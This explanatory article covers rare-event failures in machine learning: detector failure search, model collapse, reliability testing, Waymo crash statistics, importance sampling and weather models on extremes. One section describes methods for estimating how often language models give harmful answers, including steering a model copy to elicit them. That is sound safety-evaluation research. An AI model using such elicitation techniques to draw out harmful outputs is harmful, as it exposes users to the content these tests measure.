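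Mobileye runs this process with a program called Meteor, which is built around a vision-and-language model. It works on an index of millions of hours of driving. For each clip, a model has written a description of about 120 words and given scores for properties such as visibility and rarity. The index also holds embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar clips, frames and objects close together. The process then has four steps:

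1. **Name a failure class.** Meteor examines the detector's mistakes on the training data and proposes a cause. In one example, the detector misses people when bulky clothing or a foreground object hides their legs or head.
2. **Find or make variations.** Meteor turns the proposed cause into searches such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". It ranks the results and keeps the most informative. If there are too few real scenes, a video generator makes more, and can show the same scene at night, in rain or in snow.
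3. **Confirm that the failure repeats.** The detector runs on the new scenes. Meteor accepts the proposed cause only if the loss on them is significantly worse than average.
4. **Retrain.** The detector trains on samples from the accepted scenario, and the process starts again.

The third step separates a systematic weakness from a single odd image. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians overall but 30 out of 100 people in draped clothing, the weakness is probably real. However, a program that tests many explanations will accept some false ones by chance. If it tests 1,000 false explanations and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, it will accept about 50. Engineers can reduce this number by repeating the test on a second set of images. They also need to keep some images of the scenario out of retraining and use them for testing.

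Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have published the method's objective and procedure, along with sample images. In their post, they don't report error rates before and after retraining, or compare the method with adding every failure the search finds to the training data. The proposal is well explained, but outsiders don't yet know its effect on a real driving system.

The method also starts from observed failures, so even with better search it would miss any kind of scene that never appears in the logs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as one that the program can name, and argue that the long tail is huge but "enumerable" with the right tools. This is plausible for an aeroplane on the road or passengers spilling out of a bus, but much less so for failures that need six interacting conditions, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions.

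### Simulated and generated rare cases

Engineers can build a simulator by hand, from road layouts, physical rules and 3D models. This gives them exact labels and control over every condition, but the images may lack details that matter, such as dirt on the lens. A generative model instead learns from recordings how to produce new images or video. Its output often looks more realistic, but the model learns rare cases badly for the same reasons as any other network.

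In *Beyond the Norm*, a survey of generated data for rare events, Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025) explain that standard generators concentrate on the regions where examples are dense. Numerical data such as rainfall or financial losses pose another problem, because many generators work by transforming random numbers from a normal distribution. A ReLU network can stretch those numbers only in proportion to their size, so its outputs can't have a much heavier tail than the normal distribution, however long it trains.

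One solution uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a dataset. Under broad conditions, the amount by which a quantity exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that it exceeds the threshold by more than x is

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the weight of the tail. Suppose that σ is 20 mm for daily rainfall above 100 mm. If ξ is 0.2, then 0.41% of the days above the threshold have more than 300 mm. If ξ is close to zero, only 0.005% do.

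ExGAN fits this distribution to the observed extremes and then produces samples of a requested severity. HTGAN replaces the generator's normally distributed random inputs with heavy-tailed ones, and Pareto GAN estimates the weight of the tail from the data and builds it into the generator. All three can produce values beyond the largest observed one, but they depend on ξ, which is hard to estimate. With 50 observed extremes and a true ξ of 0.2, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.17, no matter how many artificial storms are generated. The data can therefore barely distinguish the two rainfall forecasts, which differ by a factor of about 90.

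Developers of driving systems increasingly use world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop after each action. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, describe several that edit traffic scenes or steer them towards dangerous encounters while keeping the movements physically plausible. Small prediction errors accumulate, so a long simulated drive can become unrealistic. Zeng and Dong also warn that more realistic images don't necessarily make a driving system safer. They recommend closed-loop tests, in which the system's own actions change what happens next.

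### Checking that generated cases are realistic

A generator can pass a general test of realism and still leave out the whole tail. With 10,000 real measurements, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two distributions match, detects differences of about 1.4 percentage points in cumulative probability. A generator that never produces the most extreme 0.1% of values differs by only 0.1 points, so the test would miss the gap. Counting the extremes directly works better, because the real data contain about ten values in that range and an equally large generated sample contains none.

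Gu and colleagues sort the available checks into eight groups, including overall similarity, coverage of extremes and performance on a later task. Another group, extreme dependence, tests whether extreme values occur together as often as they should. For example, a generator could produce realistic rain and realistic darkness but combine them too rarely, and checking each condition separately would not reveal the problem.

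The most useful check for the pedestrian detector is to train it with the generated images and test it on real images of the same rare case. If the generated people all have slightly sharp outlines, the detector may learn to rely on those outlines, score perfectly on other generated images and fail on real ones. Engineers can also use the generator to recreate the few real scenes they have, then compare the detector's output on each real scene and its recreation. A large difference shows that the simulation lacks something the detector uses. A small difference is reassuring only for similar scenes, because ten real examples provide little evidence about poses and lighting they don't include.

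### Training on model output

The risk to rare cases is greatest when each generation of models learns from the output of the previous one. Suppose each generator learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly, then produces a dataset of the same size that is the only training data for the next. If a kind of case is missing from one dataset by chance, it will be missing from every later one.

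| Real examples of a kind in the original data | Chance that it is gone after one generation | Chance that it is gone after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost zero | Less than one in a million |

Common cases remain, so the data still look normal on average. Real generators do worse than this ideal one because they underrepresent rare cases from the start and also introduce errors.

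Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this process, known as model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the cycle. The models first lost information about the tails of the original distribution. Later generations produced more and more text to which earlier ones had assigned high probability, along with strange errors that real text rarely contains. In a second experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance declined only slightly.

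Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argued that the result depends on throwing old data away. They proved that in linear regression, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If each is added to all the earlier data, including the real data, the error stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first generation. This is because the i-th dataset makes up only 1/i of the total, so it adds a squared error proportional to 1/i², and these terms have a finite sum. In language models trained on short stories, the loss rose over the generations when data was replaced, but not when it accumulated.

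Keeping real data prevents runaway decline, but it doesn't make generated data as good as real data. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied a generator that leaves out every kind of item beyond a certain rank in a Zipf distribution. With an exponent of 1.5 and a cut-off after the thousandth kind, the missing kinds hold 2.4% of all probability, so a learner that must see each kind can't get its error below 2.4%, however much generated text it trains on. In a second study, they found that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a regression model's error from falling as the dataset grows, if the generated labels are systematically wrong and training gives them the same weight as real ones.

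Developers nevertheless use synthetic text on a large scale. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. NVIDIA made the synthetic part largely by having models rewrite or summarise real web pages and write questions about them. A rare fact on a page can survive this process because the page is in the model's input, so the model can reproduce the fact without having learned it in training. Kim and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate another of the same size had a lower loss than the model it imitated, so training on model output isn't always harmful.

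In mathematics and programming, a checker can also reject wrong answers, so the remaining data contain information that the generator lacked. Generated pictures of rare road scenes have no such checker. A generator can show a fallen person in the road under many kinds of light, but if it had only ten photographs of fallen people to learn from, it has little basis for producing poses that those photographs don't show.

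## Testing a system for rare failures

After training a system on cases that are scarce, found by search or simulated, engineers still have to measure how often it fails. If failures are common, a modest random test is enough. For example, 100 failures in 10,000 trials imply a failure rate of about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. If failures are rare, the test may contain none, and engineers then have to work out what they can conclude about the failure rate from that result.

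### The rule of three

The formula for the chance that a dataset lacks a rare case also gives the chance of a clean test. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) for small p. At the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time, this equals 0.05. Then np is about 3.0, so

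p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate when testing finds no failures. After 10,000 trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6 in 10,000.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. In civil aviation, the usual target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is one in a billion (10^−9) per flight hour. Engineers would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to demonstrate that rate. This would take about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

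### Ultra-reliable software

Two papers from 1993 examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no statistical method could establish the reliability of life-critical software in a practical amount of time.

One possible shortcut is to fit a curve to the falling failure rate during debugging and extrapolate it, but this is limited by the many remaining faults that each cause failures very rarely. In 1984, Edward Adams found that about a third of the faults in large IBM programs each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. Fixing one such fault barely changes the failure rate, although a thousand of them together would cause a failure every five years.

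Another shortcut is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can take over when the other fails. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if the two versions share even 1% of their failures, perhaps because both teams misread the same requirement, they fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli pointed out that demonstrating independence at this level takes as much testing as demonstrating the reliability of the whole system. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

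The same objection applies to learned systems. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed building a self-driving car's perception from subsystems that fail almost independently, so that each could be tested with much less data than the whole system. Cameras and radar fail for different reasons, but networks trained on the same recordings have the same rare cases missing from their training data.

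Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion through Bayesian reasoning, which updates a prior belief with evidence. If engineers initially consider all failure rates equally plausible, after t hours without a failure the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Engineers can justify a much stronger claim only if they had strong reasons to trust the system before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several such reasons, including good development practice and the record of earlier products, and found none strong enough to support a failure rate of 10^−9 an hour.

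### Miles without a death

Human drivers rarely kill anyone per mile driven, so self-driving cars raise the same problem. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year at the time, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The number of miles without a death needed to show a lower rate with 95% confidence is

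n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the same formula gives only 3.9 million miles.

The figure of 275 million is a minimum, because any death during the test increases it.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
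|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

The developer must also choose the length of the test in advance. If they instead extend it after each death until the death rate looks low enough, a system as dangerous as human drivers has more than a 5% chance of passing.

A good system can also fail the test. Cars with a fifth of the human death rate would cause an average of 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, which means a 45% chance of at least one death. Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate. If the cars' death rate is 20% below the human rate, a test of about 5 billion miles has only a 50% chance of confirming that they are safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

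### Waymo's driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about the minimum distance. But the company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone, so it groups them with crashes that cause serious injuries.

The two distances are similar by coincidence, because Waymo needs a different benchmark. Its data exclude motorways, cover only a few cities and count every vehicle involved in a crash, whoever was at fault. Human drivers on comparable roads in four of its cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles between 2021 and 2024. At that rate, they would have had about six in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's record would be statistically significantly better with no fatal crashes or one, but not with two. If its true rate were a fifth of the human one, it would still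 have about a one-in-three chance of two or more. Waymo's caution is therefore reasonable, although a comparison should soon be possible.

Crashes count regardless of fault, including those that a driverless car could hardly have prevented. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Leaving out such crashes would be fair only if researchers also left out crashes in which human drivers were hit while stopped.

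The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on three crashes, when about 58 were expected. Even if the human benchmark is treated as exact, three crashes are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%.

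Deaths may not have fallen by a similar percentage, because the reduction varies widely between types of crash. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones, which include cases where another driver ran into the Waymo. If Waymo's remaining crashes are a different mix of types from human drivers' crashes, a different share of them may be fatal.

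### An independent comparison

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny collisions of driverless cars to the federal government, while people often don't report their own minor collisions to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 collisions from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They counted the 159 collisions for which they answered "yes" or "maybe", including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

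They compared those 64 with about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements of human drivers in the same areas and years, leaving out motorways. The rates in the table are per million miles.

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
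| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Waymo and human drivers drove different shares of their miles in each city, but weighting each city by Waymo's miles still gives a reduction of 67%. The Austin result is almost uninformative, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are consistent with a crash rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

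The evidence on rare types of crash is also limited. The estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% below to 269% above. No Waymo car was in a fatal crash during the study period. At the human rate there would have been about 1.1 fatal crashes, so an average human driver would have had a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance.

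Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements about which crashes people would report are subjective. Their figures for human drivers in San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo mostly drove in the city itself. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The study, a preprint, compares Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and the researchers stress that a lower crash rate than human drivers have overall does not by itself make a system "safe".

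The choice of benchmark can greatly change the result. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to account for unreported crashes and for the riskier streets where its cars drive. Its own rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first benchmark but only 47% below the second. The second comparison is probably too harsh on Waymo, because Waymo counts every alleged injury while many human injury crashes go unreported. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore depends on adjustments that researchers can't make precisely.

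Researchers can't calculate comparable crash rates for other driverless fleets. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

### New software and new cities

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system. Waymo combines miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would leave too few for each release. It had driven a little over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and added about 50 million in the next three months, or 4 million a week. A release used for six weeks would cover about 24 million miles. If no one died in those miles, the rule would show only that the release's death rate was below 12.5 per 100 million miles, about 11 times the national human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

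Discarding all earlier miles after every update would be too strict, since most of the software stays the same and engineers test each release before using it. But an update that improves ordinary driving could also introduce a failure that occurs once in 50 million miles, which would not be detectable in the combined crash rate for months. The evidence that a new release is safe therefore comes mainly from tests and engineering arguments about the changes. Hardware changes raise the same problem, as with the new version of the Ojai vehicle that Waymo (2026) announced in October 2026 for San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas.

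Expanding to a new city may cause a distribution shift. Waymo's comparison covers five areas, none with appreciable snowfall. Suppose a company starts driving 1% of its miles in snow, where its cars are 100 times as dangerous as on dry roads. Its overall death rate would roughly double, and the company could not have learned this from any number of miles on dry roads.

Waymo's results for individual cities also show that an early clean record can be weak evidence of safety. In Atlanta, its cars had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 8.6 million miles, which the company reports as a 100% reduction. The human rate would predict about two such crashes, so an average driver would have had a 15% chance of having none over the same distance.

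### Importance sampling

Simulation can provide more miles, but random simulated driving also consists mostly of uneventful miles. Importance sampling means drawing rare cases more often than they occur, then weighting each result to undo the bias. Let f(x) be the natural probability of a situation x and g(x) its probability in the simulator. If h(x) is 1 when the system fails and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated failure rate from n simulations is

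(1/n) · Σ h(x_i) · f(x_i)/g(x_i).

Each failure counts in proportion to how much less often its situation occurs on the road than in the simulator.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the person in 20% of those cases. The true collision rate is then 2 in 100,000 trips. Engineers would need to simulate about 5 million ordinary trips to estimate this rate with a relative standard error of 10%. If they instead make a pedestrian step out on half of all trips, they give each such trip a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000. A run of 1,000 trips produces about 100 collisions, and the estimate is 100 × (1/5,000)/1,000, which is again 2 in 100,000. About 900 of these trips give the same precision as 5 million ordinary ones.

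The method requires g(x) to be above zero wherever the system can fail. If the simulator's pedestrians only step out from the right, the estimate leaves out every collision with pedestrians coming from the left. The calculated standard error doesn't reveal this omission, because it comes from the same incomplete simulations.

### Why the variance explodes

A real traffic scene involves many decisions by many road users, and its weight is the product of the weights of those decisions. Suppose the simulator makes drivers change lanes in 20% of their decisions instead of the natural 10%. A lane change then has a weight of 0.5, and staying in lane has a weight of 1.125. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight is 1.0625.

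If d such decisions are independent of one another and have no effect on whether the car crashes, they multiply the average squared term in the estimate by 1.0625^d. This factor is 1.8 for 10 decisions, about 430 for 100 and 2 × 10^26 for 1,000. With 1,000 decisions, nearly every simulation has a tiny weight, and the correct average depends on a few simulations with enormous weights. The engineers almost certainly won't draw any of these, so their estimate will usually be far too low, even though the formula is unbiased.

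### Dense reinforcement learning

Most of those decisions don't need to change, because only a few moments determine whether a crash happens. A driver 200 metres away, for example, can behave naturally. If the simulator changes three decisions out of 1,000 and leaves the rest at their natural frequencies, the other 997 weights are exactly 1, and the factor falls to 1.2.

Shuo Feng and colleagues used this idea in *Nature* in 2023. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to train simulated drivers to challenge an automated car. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly because so few moments in the recordings mattered. Their "dense" version removed the moments that were not safety-critical and connected the rest, so the program learned only from those that affected crashes. Liu and Feng later stated their curse-of-rarity theorem for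 this method.

The trained drivers behave normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre only when it is likely to matter. Weighting the results then corrects for these added manoeuvres. Feng and colleagues reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary driving. They also tested a real car on motorway and urban test tracks, adding virtual traffic to what its software perceived.

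The method speeds up estimation of the crash rate in the simulated world. If the model of natural driving makes sudden braking half as common as it really is, the method will quickly produce a precise but wrong estimate. The speed-up also depends on identifying the critical moments. A car whose camera fails in low sunlight may crash in a scene that the program classifies as harmless, and such scenes then remain as rare as in ordinary simulation.

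### Forecasting the worst inputs to a language model

Developers of language models face a similar gap between testing and use. They may test a model on a thousand queries before release, and people then send it billions. By the rule of three, a thousand harmless answers show only that fewer than about 0.3% of such queries produce a harmful answer.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal many times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A query with a probability of 1% and one with a probability of one in a billion would usually both pass a single trial, but the first is a much stronger warning.

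The method uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from the worst queries in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n, and they fit this relation to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose Q is 0.03% for n = 100 and 1.8% for n = 1,000, so that −ln Q falls from about 8 to 4. If −ln Q keeps halving with each tenfold increase in n, it reaches 2 at n = 10,000 and 1 at n = 100,000. The corresponding values of Q are 14% and 37%, far higher than the elicitation probability of any query in the test.

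They compared the forecasts with results from up to 500,000 simulated queries. The table gives the average error in factors of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries.

| Quantity forecast | Error of the extreme-value method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
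| Share of queries above a high threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and off by more than that the rest of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, and an overestimate is safer here than an underestimate.

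These results are accurate enough to warn developers about a growing risk, but not to certify that a risk is low. In most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed text, which takes little computation but is only a proxy for the probability of any harmful answer. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source. This assumption is weakest for deliberate misuse, because people trying to misuse a model change their queries when the first ones fail.

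### Sampling rare outputs

Measuring a low elicitation probability directly takes many samples. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have a 95% chance of producing none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. The method samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

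They alter the copy by activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. The weight of a 300-token answer is the product of 300 ratios, so the variance explodes as it does with the driving simulator. Their solution is similar too. The altered model writes only the first part of the answer, and the original model writes the rest, where every ratio is 1. They can also mix the original model's probabilities into the altered model's, so that the mixture can produce every answer the original can. They then search over these settings for the combination that should give the least noisy estimate.

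In tests with 313 harmful requests and five fairly small open models, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples per request, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Testing each request once would have missed most of the risk. One 8-billion-parameter model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them across 10,000 random samples per request.

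The comparison is least informative for the rarest outputs. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples produced no harmful answer, so they could not directly check estimates far below one in 10,000, and some of their estimates are below one in a billion. A second model judges whether each answer is harmful, and its mistakes matter more as harm gets rarer. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 and the true rate is one in 10,000, a direct count would be mostly false alarms. The method also requires access to the tested model's internal workings, and the experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering.

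Small changes in wording could also change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one request is weak evidence about a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues therefore combined their estimates across many requests to predict the worst case among other requests. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests into two groups at random, and most requests in the second group had paraphrases in the first.

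### Probabilistic guarantees

Some researchers want to replace estimates with guarantees. Conformal prediction, for example, uses labelled cases to calibrate a model that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. It guarantees that the set includes the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%, whatever the model. But this probability is an average over cases from the same source, so, like a low generalisation error, it can be achieved even if the model fails completely on a rare kind of case.

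David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system would need three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of harm, and a verifier that proves an upper limit on the probability of harm in that model. A proof can cover every situation in the model, including combinations that no test would sample. Such proofs already work for narrow properties, such as showing that a controller always leaves enough braking distance if its sensors are accurate.

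The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose a verifier proves a failure rate of at most 10^−9 an hour, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something that raises the rate to 10^−6. The expected failure rate is then about 10^−9 + 0.01 × 10^−6, or 1.1 × 10^−8, which is 11 times the proven limit. For the possible omission to add less than the proven limit itself, engineers would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the model has no such omission. They can't get that confidence from a clean test record, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave in 1993.

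A guarantee for a general AI system in an open environment seems unrealistic at present, because nobody has a complete model of how people and institutions respond to what the system does. Guarantees are more promising for parts of a system, or for a simple controller that can override a learned one, because engineers can state the assumptions behind the guarantee and check them while the system runs.

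An estimate or proof of a system's failure rate covers only the kinds of events that its simulator, test set or world model can produce. Suppose the missing mass, the probability that a future scene is of a kind absent from all three, is one in 100,000. The system might fail on every such scene. To claim a failure rate below one in 100,000, engineers need either evidence about how the system handles unfamiliar scenes or an operating domain that excludes them.

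## Rare events in weather forecasting, medicine and driving

Weather researchers can test how a learned system handles an unfamiliar event by deleting one kind of storm from the historical record, training a model on the rest and running it on the deleted storms.

### A model trained without strong cyclones

A learned weather model takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state a few hours later. Repeating this step gives a forecast for several days. Most such models learn from ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

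In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained FourCastNet, an early learned model, on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest class of tropical cyclone, from 2018 to 2023.

| What the team removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
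|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| The quarter with Category 3–5 cyclones anywhere in the tropics | Storms barely strengthened |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Partly successful in the Western Pacific |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Partly successful in the North Atlantic |

The team trained each version five times from different random starting points and ran every model from 51 slightly different initial states per storm. They measured a storm's strength by its sea-level pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. The third version was trained on no examples of tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa), while all the test storms fell below 970 hPa.

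In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds sped up by 140 km/h in a day. A weather model trained on data that included strong cyclones predicted that the storm's pressure would drop below 970 hPa in nearly all of its 255 forecasts, although about a day late. In every forecast from a version trained without strong cyclones, the storm weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. This version also predicted weakening when a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in its training data. The smaller amount of training data can't explain the failure, because removing a random quarter of the data did no harm.

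The version trained without strong cyclones predicted ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the other versions, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem. Comparing the forecasts for Lee with one another would not have revealed it either, because they all made the same mistake.

Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean basin hurt the forecasts much less. Both versions predicted that every test storm in the affected basin would strengthen, many of them to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the one trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though the training data contained many with equally low pressure. Temperature contrasts drive those storms, whereas heat from condensing water vapour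 drives tropical cyclones. FourCastNet could apparently transfer what it had learned about strong tropical cyclones to another ocean, but could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones.

Sun and colleagues expect other models to fail in the same way because they learn similarly, but they tested only one model and one kind of event. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for StormGen, a model that generates rainfall. Its developers removed the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data. They then gave the model the initial rainfall of each missing storm and set it to generate extreme storms. Many of the generated storms lay beyond the boundary that separated the missing storms from the training data. However, generating a plausible storm is easier than forecasting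 a particular one. The training data may also have included storms only slightly weaker than the missing ones, whereas the gap in the cyclone experiment was at least 18 hPa.

### Forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

Each FourCastNet model took about a week to train on four specialised chips, so instead of training new models, most researchers test existing ones on events that broke local records.

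Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind in 2020, counting each grid point and time separately. The learned models were mostly more accurate over the whole year, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew roughly in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. The researchers concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In a press release from KIT (2026), Zhang's university, co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

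Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect forecast. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose temperatures on a certain kind of day follow a normal distribution with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The best single forecast is 38°C. On the 7% of these days that exceed 41°C, the true temperature averages 41.9°C, so the forecast is 3.9 degrees too low on average. On the 0.6% that exceed 43°C, it is 5.6 degrees too low. If researchers score only the days above 41°C, a forecaster who predicts 42°C every day looks better than one who gives the best forecast. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

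HRES is a single physical simulation, so it doesn't smooth its forecast towards the average. It predicts more records than the learned models, including more that don't happen. Zhang later helped re-examine the question in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The table gives its results for record heat in 2022.

| Model | Records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
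|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally did best on a score that covers only observed records. The learned models did better at longer lead times on a score that includes false alarms, but this score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. Biegert and colleagues also measured how informative each forecast was after correcting its systematic errors. The models performed similarly on this measure, though Pangu-Weather was the weakest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that learned models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings. An emergency planner who cares more about misses than false alarms could therefore still use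 the learned models, but issue warnings at a lower predicted temperature.

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, instead of a single average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles, and 11% to 21% for the other. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based range to 9% to 16%, so this measure alone doesn't show that the learned models were better at modelling heat. They still beat the corrected ensemble on scores that count both misses and false alarms.

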